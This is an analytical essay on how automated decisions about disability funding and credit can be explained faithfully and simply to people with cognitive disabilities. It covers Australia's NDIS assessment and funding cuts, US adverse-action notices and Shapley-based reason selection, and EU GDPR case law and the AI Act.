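Parliament left the levels, amounts and maximums to rules that the minister makes. The rules can incorporate documents written by the agency, such as a price list or an assessment manual, and the agency can revise these at any time. The minister must ensure that any incorporated document is on the agency's website. An assessors' manual that formed part of the rules would therefore be public, unlike the one in Idaho, though a manual used only for training might not be. Because these documents can change, a faithful explanation would also have to use the version that applied on the day.

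A low amount could have several causes under this method. The scheme funds only needs that arise directly from a disability that qualified the person for it. In one of the memorandum's examples, Josephine has an intellectual disability and type 2 diabetes. Her budget covers help with cooking, shopping and managing her medication, but not insulin, because her diabetes does not qualify. The explanation "We do not pay for diabetes" would be true and just as easy to read as "You do not need help with diabetes", which would be false. Another person's amount might be low because of a maximum, or because the assessor recorded the wrong need. Of these three causes, only the assessor's error is a mistake about the person.

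Levels of need also make it harder to say how much a mistake matters. Suppose the rules gave $30,000 to people who score 40 to 59 points and $45,000 to people who score 60 to 79. A mistake that lowered someone's score from 61 to 58 would cost them $15,000, but the same three-point mistake would not change the budget of someone who should have scored 53. These numbers are invented, but any method with steps can produce this difference. People whose letters listed their answers but not the nearest boundary could not tell whether an appeal was worthwhile.

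### The dispute over the I-CAN

Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, put the critics' case to a Senate committee in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*. Drawing partly on newspaper reports, they write that staff will have no discretion to change the funding and plans that the I-CAN generates. An assessor who disagreed with the result could only request a new assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson for the agency had answered such criticism by saying that the I-CAN is "not an automated system", because trained and accredited assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues respond that involving a person makes a system less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome.

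The critics seem to be right on this point, if their account of the staff's powers is accurate. Idaho's assessors were human too, and a formula still fixed the budgets. But human assessors still have some value, because one who listens well can improve the answers that go into the calculation. The government also argues that the method should give similar budgets to people with similar needs. In response to a complaint from its consultations that assessors might rely on irrelevant or incorrect records, the law removes their broad discretion to consider anything the agency holds about a person. The rules will specify what assessors must and must not consider.

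Consistency is useful only if the method measures need well. Weisenberger (2026) argues in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, an article on a campaigning news site, that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the tool. The article cites an anonymous tip and an independent researcher's Senate submission. This is a critic's claim and has not been established. Georgia van Toorn, an expert on the scheme whom the Parliamentary Library quotes, welcomes assessment by need but wants the algorithm, its modelling, its classification rules and its training data opened to scrutiny. Publishing the rules would meet part of her demand and let participants check the arithmetic, but not whether the amounts were adequate.

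### What a computer program may decide

The agency's chief executive may now arrange for computer programs to make decisions under four sections of the scheme's main Act. The Parliament of Australia explains that one section covers the contents of existing plans, where a program could sort supports into groups. The other three cover payments. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, and a program could reject a claim that arrived too late or would exceed the plan's funding. The minister can add further sections, but Parliament can disallow them.

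A program may even make a decision that involves discretion or judgement, but only by following a written procedure. The CEO must list circumstances in which the answer is always yes or always no, and a person decides everything else. For instance, a program could approve a piece of equipment that costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and fits the person's plan. The CEO must publish the procedure seven days before making it. Such decisions should be easy to explain faithfully because the program follows a short list of conditions. For example, "We said no because we got your claim after 90 days" could be a simple and complete explanation.

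The government's plainer account of these powers is narrower than the law. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing wrote in a fact sheet, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), that the agency could use computers for "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". This describes most of the likely work but omits what the critics object to: the use of discretion, the contents of plans and the minister's power to extend the list.

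The new budget method is not on the list. The Parliament of Australia expects computers at least to help officials with complex calculations for new budgets, and leaves open whether they will do more. The agency needs no special authority for a program that only calculates or recommends, so it seems that a program could work out a person's entire budget and an official could approve it without the law counting this as a computer's decision.

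When a program makes a decision that already requires a notice, the agency must disclose this in the notice to the participant, although the decision remains valid if the agency forgets. The agency apparently does not have to disclose that a program calculated a budget if an official then approved it. These provisions also do not add the duty to give reasons that Brennan and colleagues had asked for, so a right to reasons has to come from elsewhere in Australian law.

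Parliament set stricter requirements for debts. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, if the agency believes a participant owes it money, it must say why, allow 28 days for a reply, and then explain how and why it decided to recover the money. By contrast, Brennan and colleagues report that the Australian Taxation Office sent up to 200,000 automated letters about old debts without explaining how the debts had arisen, and later apologised.

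### What a reviewer may change

A participant can ask the agency to review many of its decisions, and can then ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to reconsider the merits. The Parliament of Australia treats a computer program's decision as the CEO's own, so automating a decision neither adds nor removes a right of review.

The CEO can also replace a program's decision with a better one and backdate it to the day of the original. Brennan and colleagues foresee a bottleneck, because the CEO cannot delegate this power and need not consider requests to use it. They also feared that it would restrict internal review, since the Act bars officials from reviewing decisions they took part in. The memorandum describes a clause that lifts this bar for the CEO when a program made the decision, which addresses the concern about internal review but not the one about a bottleneck.

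The tribunal's power over the new budgets is less certain. Brennan and colleagues cite a government fact sheet from January 2026 that treats the assessment as "an input into the decision to approve a plan", not as a reviewable decision. They conclude that the tribunal could order another assessment but could no longer change the plan. The memorandum confirms that the tribunal can arrange a replacement assessment when it reviews the approval of a plan. If that is all it can do, it will be as limited as Idaho's hearing officers. Participants would then have to contest the answers in the assessment, so an explanation would most need to include those answers.

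A court can do even less. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses application to restore disability support funding* (2026) concerns a 17-year-old with severe autism and epilepsy whose funding the agency reduced in September 2026, separately from the October reductions. The judge accepted, for the purposes of the urgent application, that the lower funding exposed him to a risk of inadequate care. But the court could not replace the agency's funding decision with its own, and it found no arguable case that the agency had acted unlawfully. The tribunal had already refused to suspend the September plan, and its full review was not due until December.

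Participants can also request a new assessment of their plan before it ends, but only after a significant and ongoing change in their abilities or circumstances. If the agency has not answered within 90 days, the law treats this as a refusal. The person can challenge it, but might not have been given any reasons to respond to.

### The reductions that began in October

The minister makes the October reductions through a "support determination", a legal instrument that cuts the funding for a kind of support by a percentage. The reductions do not depend on anyone's assessment. Parliament allows them only for the scheme's financial sustainability, and the minister must consider participants' safety. The cuts can apply to two kinds of support: help with social, economic and community participation, such as going to a dance class or a library, and help with improving daily living skills.

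The government expects average yearly spending per participant on community participation to fall from about $31,000 to about $26,000 over two years. The Parliamentary Library, citing a government analysis, notes that people with intellectual disabilities are among those who may lose more than most, because these activities take up a larger share of their funding. Critics quoted in SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) argue that the cuts will cause harm and doubt that state-run alternatives will be ready in time.

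The memorandum illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical participant, Omar, who has $40,000 a year for community participation, and a hypothetical cut of 25%. If Omar's plan renews automatically, he can spend only $30,000, but the plan still shows $40,000 because its wording does not change. The agency must notify him that the cut affects this amount when it sends him the plan. For a renewed plan, it must do so "as soon as practicable", which may be more than a week after the plan starts, though it also intends to write in advance.

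If an official reassesses Omar and decides that $35,000 is reasonable instead of $40,000, the 25% cut leaves him $26,250. The reassessment and the cut together reduce his budget by $13,750, but he can seek a review only of the official's judgement, not of the percentage. If he won back the full $40,000, the cut would still apply and he would have $30,000. He would gain $3,750 from the review, less than the $5,000 difference between the two assessments.

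The government argues that the percentage resembles legislation, because it applies to a whole group and does not depend on one person's circumstances. Automatic renewals likewise involve no decision that a tribunal could review. The argument is reasonable for the percentage itself, which no fact about Omar could change, but facts about a person can still affect the result. In another of the memorandum's examples, Connor has $73,000, including $46,000 for support at work, which is exempt. A 50% cut to the other $27,000 leaves him $59,500. If the agency wrongly recorded only $36,000 as support at work, he would lose another $5,000. He could notice the error only if he were shown how the agency had divided the money, and he would presumably have to complain to the agency, since the tribunal does not review the reduction.

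### The agency's notice compared with the law

The agency announced the reductions in a short, plain-language web notice, NDIS's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026). It also offered easy read leaflets on the reductions and on extra help for people who need 24-hour support. The leaflets may contain more or less information than the notice, which is the version for participants in general.

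The notice includes much of what the law says. The agency names the two kinds of support, gives the dates for new, reassessed and renewed plans, and lists supports that the cuts do not affect, such as help with eating, dressing and medication. It also states, "This change isn't a reviewable decision." A reader can learn from the notice whether a cut is coming and roughly when.

The cause is much less clear. The agency attributes the reductions to the new laws but not to the aim of limiting the scheme's cost, even though the minister may make them only for that purpose. It does explain that other supports are spared for participants' safety and wellbeing. It adds that the effects will differ because every plan reflects individual goals, circumstances and needs. That is true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that someone had considered their needs before reducing their budget. The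 notice also gives no percentage, so nobody could use it to check the amount.

The most serious omission concerns appeals. The agency says that the change is not reviewable, but that people can request a new plan if their abilities or circumstances have changed. It does not mention that people can still seek a review of officials' decisions about reasonable and necessary supports, even if nothing has changed. Omar might conclude from the notice that he had to accept the whole $13,750 loss, when he could still contest the part that came from the official's judgement.

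People who need 24-hour support could miss the deadline for asking the agency to vary their plan, because the notice leaves it out. According to the notice, they can apply if the scheme pays for their 24-hour support and they have at least $215,030 across three parts of their budget. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says they must also apply within 90 days of the cut reaching their plan. The notice links to a further page on the subject, but that is a poor place for a time limit if readers already find one page hard.

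None of these omissions makes the text much easier to read. If the official had lowered Omar's figure because he now goes out less often, a personal letter in simple language could include both reasons:

"You had $40,000 to go out and join in. Now you have $26,250. There are 2 reasons.

We think you go out less. So we changed $40,000 to $35,000. If this is wrong, you can ask us to look again. You could get $3,750 more.

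The government wants the NDIS to cost less. A new law takes away a quarter of this money, which is $8,750. You cannot appeal against this part.

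## Credit refusals in the United States and the short list of reasons

Omar's letter could give every reason for his lower budget because there were only two. A lender's model may combine dozens of facts about an applicant. When an American lender refuses credit, the law requires only the "principal reasons", so someone has to decide which facts to name. A short list suits people who find long texts hard, but it may leave out a fact that the applicant could have proved wrong.

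Congress created the duty to give reasons in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. The detailed rules, in Regulation B, cover "adverse actions", which include refusing a loan, worsening the terms of an account and declining to raise a credit limit. A lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. For an adverse action, it must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. Some people with cognitive disabilities will need help to ask.

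### What the lender must disclose

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. Its official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". They must also be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach its qualifying score. If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may name only factors that the system scored and must include every principal reason, even one whose connection with repaying a loan is unclear, such as "age of automobile". Regulation B therefore requires lenders to give faithful reasons even when a false reason would be more plausible.

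The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. The CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". The shorter phrase tells an applicant which entry mattered, but not what the lender had recorded or whether it was too low. In Idaho, Judge Winmill rejected letters for lacking such details.

Regulation B doesn't set a number of reasons. The CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help, but it cites no study of readers for this number. Lenders can describe the refusal in any words, so "We said no to your loan" is acceptable. If the lender used a credit score, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors behind it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors do not count as the reasons for the refusal, so an applicant can receive two overlapping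 lists.

The CFPB also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for length of credit history and 30 for past payments. Applicants who only just passed average 25 and 45, so this applicant falls 5 points short on history and 15 on payments. All applicants average 50 and 55, which makes the shortfall 30 points on history and 25 on payments. A lender that gave only one reason could lawfully name either factor, depending on the method it used.

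### The rules after the changes of 2025 and 2026

The CFPB once gave lenders more detailed advice about AI. Many lenders use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) told them not to tick the closest reason if it was not the true one. In one example, a model refuses an applicant because of their profession. The lender would probably break the law by writing "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", even if it saw the profession as a sign of future income. "We said no because of your job" would be true and easier to read. In another example, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

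The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 circular stating that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give reasons (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals were not necessarily final. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, lawyers for consumers can still use the documents in court.

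The duty remains because the circulars only explained existing law, and the rule against ticking the closest reason comes from the official commentary on Regulation B. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that neither the withdrawal nor a later change to the regulation affected the notice requirements. But lenders have lost the circulars' worked examples, which were the clearest official account of how the rules apply to AI.

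The later change was a rule that the CFPB published in April 2026, effective in July. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, lists the rule's three subjects: disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes. Disparate impact means that a lender's practice harms a protected group more than others, whether or not the lender intended it. The CFPB will no longer use statistical analysis to look for this under the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Individual notices may now matter more as evidence of discrimination, but they are a poor substitute for statistical analysis, since one person's reasons can't reveal a pattern. Two organisations sued over the rule on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over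 Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a report for the National Consumer Law Center, which is one of their representatives.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require more of banks than Regulation B does. Banks there must disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse a loan or new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). The full data could overwhelm someone with a cognitive disability, but a helper could find a mistake in it that the short list of reasons left out.

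In November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, warned that lenders' use of rent and employment records could lead to unfair lending. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a borrower's rights after a refusal depend partly on how the lender obtained the rental record. As in Idaho, the borrower needs to know who supplied the record.

### How a Shapley method selects the reasons

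With a simple scorecard, a lender can find the reasons by subtraction. This does not work when the effect of one fact depends on another. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a solution, for which the bank later filed a patent application. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start with a model that estimates the probability that an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The bank refuses anyone whose probability is above a threshold. Their method belongs to the same family as SHAP and works like this:

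1. The bank chooses a reference applicant whom it would approve.
2. A computer starts with the reference applicant's facts and replaces them one at a time with the refused applicant's facts. It records how much each replacement raises the risk score.
3. It does this for every possible order of replacement and averages the results for each fact.
4. The bank names the facts with the largest averages.

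With two facts, there are two orders. Let f be the risk score, D₁ and D₂ the declined applicant's facts, and A₁ and A₂ those of the approved reference applicant. The contribution of the first fact is:

E₁ = ½ {[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]}

Both differences measure the effect of the first fact, one with the second fact set to the declined applicant's value and the other with it set to the reference applicant's. The contributions of all the facts add up exactly to the difference between the two applicants' scores. The score is usually the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. The number of calculations doubles with each added fact, but Nair and colleagues consider up to about 20 facts manageable.

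They tried the method on 50,000 simulated credit card customers, using a neural network with ten facts about each. The refusal threshold was a 25% probability of default, and the reference applicant's probability was 1.6%. They explained two refusals, combining closely related facts into five groups:

| Group of facts | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
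| Recent credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Overdue payments | 0% | 75.7% |
| Balances owed | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Share of available credit in use | 0.5% | −0.3% |

The percentages are shares of the difference from the reference applicant, and a negative share means the facts lowered the applicant's risk. Grouping can change which reasons the applicant receives. Before grouping, the two largest contributions for the riskier applicant were the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue and the total amount overdue. A bank that named two reasons would have cited overdue payments twice and left out the short credit history.

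The reference applicant also matters. The applicant with a 29.4% risk was just over the threshold and needed to improve by only 0.22 on the log-odds scale. The gap to the reference applicant was 3.24, about 15 times as much. Lenders had requested this applicant's credit history three times in the past year, and these inquiries together contributed 1.01. Nair and colleagues report that the effect of inquiries was mostly linear, so each one probably added about 0.34. If one inquiry was a recording error, correcting it would probably have reversed the refusal. But if the bank gave only one reason, it would be the length of the credit history.

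Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing a refused applicant with a reference applicant close to the standard for approval. A refused applicant wants to know why the bank refused rather than approved, and one of the CFPB's accepted methods uses people who only just passed. Nair and colleagues discuss using the nearest point where the bank would approve as the reference, but they note that the boundary is itself an estimate and that a different reference for each person may be hard to explain to customers.

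Nair and colleagues also recommend making the model easier to explain. They constrained their network so that more overdue payments, for example, could never lower the predicted risk. The constrained network predicted defaults in new data slightly better than an unconstrained one. They warn against models that jump from one risk level to another, because two nearly identical applicants can then receive very different scores. Such changes make the model's behavior simpler, so the bank can give a simpler explanation without making it less faithful.

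### A combined cause missing from the notice

Even with a suitable reference applicant, averaging can push an important reason down the list. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (overdue payments) adds 3 by itself, and inquiries add 2.5. The applicant has all four problems, which add 9.5 in total.

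In half of the possible orders, the computer replaces the history before the utilisation. The history then adds nothing, and the utilisation adds 4. In the other half it is the reverse. Each therefore receives an average of 2:

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Improvement if only this is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

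A bank that gives two reasons will name delinquency and inquiries. Both reasons are true, but correcting the history or the utilisation would help more than correcting either. If the bank had recorded the wrong utilisation, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

The 4 points are divided between the two factors because giving each the full 4 would make the contributions add up to 13.5, when the actual difference is only 9.5. A bank could avoid the problem here by treating history and utilisation as one factor, whose joint contribution of 4 would then be the largest. But the bank would first have to notice the interaction, and the applicant would have to understand a reason with two parts.

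Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. Suppose a penalty applies if either the history is short or the utilisation is high, and the applicant has both problems. Correcting one leaves the whole penalty in place, so neither factor appears to matter. Joan had the same problem with the model that combined living alone and cooking. SHAP's figure for her household overstated what a correction would restore, whereas the 2 for utilisation understates it. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not propose a replacement for the Shapley ranking.

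### Three measures that disagree

Measuring which list is more faithful may not settle the matter, because the result can depend on the measure. Shanklin and colleagues examine three measures from earlier research and prove that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In the formulas, s(x) is the score supporting the decision about applicant x, φ is the set of contributions in the explanation, and R is the set of factors it names.

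**Infidelity** = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Here I is a change to the applicant's facts, φ·I is the change in score that the contributions predict, and E is the average over many such changes. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

**Sufficiency** = s(x) − s(x with only R)

This measures how much of the score is lost when only the named factors are kept. A lower value is better because it means the named factors were almost enough to produce the result.

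**Comprehensiveness** = s(x) − s(x without R)

This is how much the score falls when the named factors are removed. A higher value is better because it means the result depended heavily on those factors.

For their proof, Shanklin and colleagues invented a model with four inputs and three explanations of one output, each the best on a different measure. In the loan example, too, the best explanation depends on the measure. The table below compares three pairs of reasons, where "removing" a factor means giving it the reference applicant's value. Infidelity is calculated by changing one factor at a time. It requires the factors' contributions as well as their names, so it does not apply to the last pair.

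| Reasons named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries, from the Shapley contributions | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| History and utilisation, from the effects of single corrections | 0 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | – | 6.5 | 7 |

The effects of single corrections score best on infidelity, because those effects are exactly what it tests here. On the other two measures, the Shapley pair, delinquency and inquiries, scores better than history and utilisation, because the Shapley pair accounts for 5.5 points and the other pair for 4.

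The last pair, utilisation and delinquency, is the best of the three on comprehensiveness and the worst on sufficiency. Removing utilisation also ends its joint effect with the short history, so removing utilisation and delinquency takes away 4 + 3 = 7 points. If only utilisation and delinquency remain, the history is no longer short, so the joint effect is also gone. That leaves only the 3 points for delinquency, a loss of 6.5 points.

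### Choosing a measure for an appeal

Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these measures is the single correct measure of faithfulness. "Delinquency and inquiries" could mean that these factors were enough for a refusal, or that the refusal depended on them, and the bank's list doesn't specify which. The measures would disagree even if every calculation were exact, so the choice between them has to be based on the form of the explanation, the rules about what it must contain, and its purpose.

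This may give lenders too much freedom, since a lender could pick whichever measure makes its notices look best. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to state and justify their choices so that others can criticise them. That would help, but applicants are in no position to criticise a measure, so a regulator would probably have to do it.

Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, which requires the bank to give its real reasons even if the applicant can do nothing about them. The notices are also supposed to help applicants improve their credit and correct errors. Shanklin and colleagues think the last two purposes count against the Shapley ranking in the loan example, but they don't reject it.

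They do not discuss readers who can keep only one or two reasons in mind. The following is an inference from their argument, and nobody appears to have tested it on applicants with cognitive disabilities.

Suppose the applicant in the loan example needs to improve by 3.5 points. Correcting either the history or the utilisation would be enough to reverse the refusal, but correcting only the delinquency or only the inquiries would not. The best single reason to give for an appeal is therefore the history or the utilisation. If the applicant can manage two reasons, the bank should name both, since either entry might be wrong. Yet this pair has the lowest comprehensiveness of any two factors in the example. A bank that chose reasons by comprehensiveness would name only one of them, together with delinquency, and the applicant might never check the other. A bank that chose by sufficiency would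 name delinquency and inquiries, and correcting just one of those would not reverse the refusal.

Now suppose the applicant needs only 2 points. Any of the four corrections would be enough, so the size of the effect no longer matters. The bank should then name the entry that is most likely to be wrong and that the applicant could recognise as wrong. People may remember whether they paid a bill but have no idea how many lenders asked for their credit history. None of the three measures accounts for this, because they compare an explanation only with the model.

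The wording also depends on the purpose. An explanation of why the bank refused would have to describe how history and utilisation combine. For an appeal, a counterfactual is enough: "Our records say you owe $4,800 on your credit card. Your limit is $5,000. Is this wrong? If it is, tell us. Then we could say yes." This is sound if correcting the utilisation would reverse the refusal, though it leaves out the other three factors. It also includes the recorded amount. Regulation B does not require this, but the applicant needs it to notice a mistake.

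The same message would be false if either problem alone were enough for the penalty. The bank would then have to name both entries and explain that the penalty would be unjustified only if both were wrong. That is harder to understand, and someone who can keep only one reason in mind would probably need a helper.

A lender could not lawfully send only the short message if there were other principal reasons. It could list the one or two reasons most useful for an appeal first, followed by the rest. A different order might suit someone who wanted to improve their credit, since they could lower their utilisation by paying off a card but would have to wait for their credit history to lengthen.

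## European law on explanations that must be simple and checkable

In the European Union, someone refused by a computer can ask for the data it had on them and an explanation of how it used that data. An American lender, by contrast, can give its reasons for refusing credit without disclosing what it had on record. Both European rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has bound companies and public bodies since 2018. The leading judgment on what the explanation must contain, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), requires it to be faithful and understandable to the recipient. It is much less clear whether someone with an intellectual disability can therefore insist on an easy-read version.

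### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer known as CK a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that rates people's credit, had assessed her by computer and found that her credit was not good enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her anything more because of its trade secrets.

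The firm had already sent CK a score and told her that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she could not understand from this how the firm had reached the score. The firm sent nothing further, but Vienna's city authorities, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had done enough, so CK went to court again.

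The Vienna Administrative Court found clear signs that the firm's information was false. The score CK received indicated very good credit, yet she had been refused on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The explanation "We gave each fact about you equal weight" is short and easy to read, but it could not explain the refusal, and CK had no way to test it.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that the firm should give her at least:

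- the data about her that it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the firm had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other items. A statistician could have made good use of this material, but most customers could not, and it included other people's data. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR requires, and in particular whether people must receive enough information to verify that an explanation is true. The Vienna court feared that otherwise firms could give false explanations and the right would be useless.

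### What the Court required

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union compared the translations of "meaningful". The Dutch word means "useful", the Romanian word means "relevant", and the German and English words can mean either "easy to understand" or "valuable". The Court decided that all these meanings apply together, so a firm must provide information that is useful, relevant and easy to understand.

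The Court also reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their Article 22 rights to express their view of it and contest it. It concluded that Article 15 gives a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible account of how lenders generally assess people would not be enough.

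A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, even if it were sound and complete, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court thus accepted that a good explanation leaves things out, but it did not accept complexity as a reason to give no explanation. At a minimum, people must be able to understand which of their data the computer used.

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If, for example, her address had decided the matter, the firm could write: "We looked at your age, your address and your sex. Your address gave you a low score. With an address in another area, your score would have been high enough." CK could then check that the firm had the right address and object to being judged by where she lives.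 The Court did not specify which changes a firm must describe. That choice matters when facts affect the result only in combination, as in some credit models.

The Court's answer on verification is less satisfying, because the Court did not require an explanation to contain enough for its recipient to test it. It pointed out that another part of Article 15 already lets people see their data, including data the firm generated itself, and check that they are correct. CK could therefore obtain the credit profile that led to the refusal, and the firm had to explain why that profile differed from the favourable score it had sent her. With this information, CK could find an error in her address but not check whether the address had really affected the decision.

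Splitting the information this way could be awkward for a reader like Joan. She would receive the sentence "If you lived alone, you would get 20 hours" under one part of Article 15 and the entry about her sister under another, perhaps in the middle of a long file. The requirement of clear language covers both. An agency could print the entry next to the counterfactual, and a reader who struggles with long documents would need the two together.

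### Trade secrets and official checks

Austrian law generally refused people access to their data if doing so would reveal a business secret. The Court held that a country cannot decide this in advance. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see but should not leave them with no information at all.

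Simple explanations disclose very little of the formula. A competitor could not rebuild a scoring model from one sentence about CK's address, so a firm would struggle to justify withholding it. But CK could not use that sentence to check the model either. An authority could check the model for her, since the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs and binds its staff to secrecy. Under the judgment, however, firms must hand over their secrets only when they rely on secrecy to limit an explanation. The judgment does not set up routine comparisons of explanations with models, so if a reader believes a false reason, the error will probably go unnoticed.

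The law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* finds it unclear when and how firms must submit their secrets. Twelve days after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade body to make firms aware of people's special right to information about credit scoring. CK, whose case concerned a contract for €10 a month, still had to wait because the Court of Justice only interprets EU law and the Vienna court had to apply its answer. More than five years had passed since she won the first ruling.

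### How the duties fit together

Three other laws affect how an organisation explains a decision. The AI Act regulates AI systems in the EU, the European Accessibility Act sets accessibility rules for certain products and services, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities binds the EU and all its member states.

| Law | Where it applies | What it provides | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
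| GDPR, Articles 12, 15 and 22 | Decisions made solely by computer that seriously affect someone | An explanation, the person's data and, in many cases, a human review | "Clear and plain" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" |
| Accessibility Act | Consumer banking, among other services | Understandable information | No harder than level B2 |
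| UN convention, Articles 9, 13 and 21 | Duties of governments | Accessible information and access to justice | Accessible formats, including plain language |

The word "solely" could have made the GDPR easy to avoid, since an organisation might have someone sign whatever the computer produced. The Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The same reasoning may apply to an official who approves a budget calculated by a program, as could happen in Australia, but the SCHUFA case concerned two separate organisations, the agency and the lender.

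The right to contest a decision is also limited, because Article 22 expressly guarantees it only where the automated decision is necessary for a contract or based on the person's consent. Decisions about public benefits are usually based on legislation, and for those Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" to protect people. The GDPR's preamble lists an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision among the safeguards for every case, but a preamble cannot create rights by itself. Joan would probably have to rely on her country's ordinary rules on benefit appeals.

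Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions in which people play a larger part. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue that the article covers any use of AI that can by its nature substantially influence the result. The preamble suggests that it covers only decisions based mainly on the AI's output. They also argue that an organisation cannot escape the duty to explain by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for a minor task.

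The relevant list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits and those that assess people's creditworthiness. But the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, which probably excludes a formula that officials wrote out in full, like Joan's. The GDPR makes no such distinction. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so after the SCHUFA judgment it adds less than its drafters expected.

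For loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to a comprehensible explanation and a human review when a lender assesses an applicant automatically. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, Austria's version would require lenders to use relevant and accurate information about income and spending. Lenders could not take this information from social networks or discriminate on grounds such as disability. An applicant can hold a lender to these rules only if the explanation includes the facts the lender used.

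### When the AI Act's right begins

On a plain reading, people have had the right in Article 86 since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, though lawyers can argue about this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that an amendment in July 2026 postponed most duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but left the general date unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

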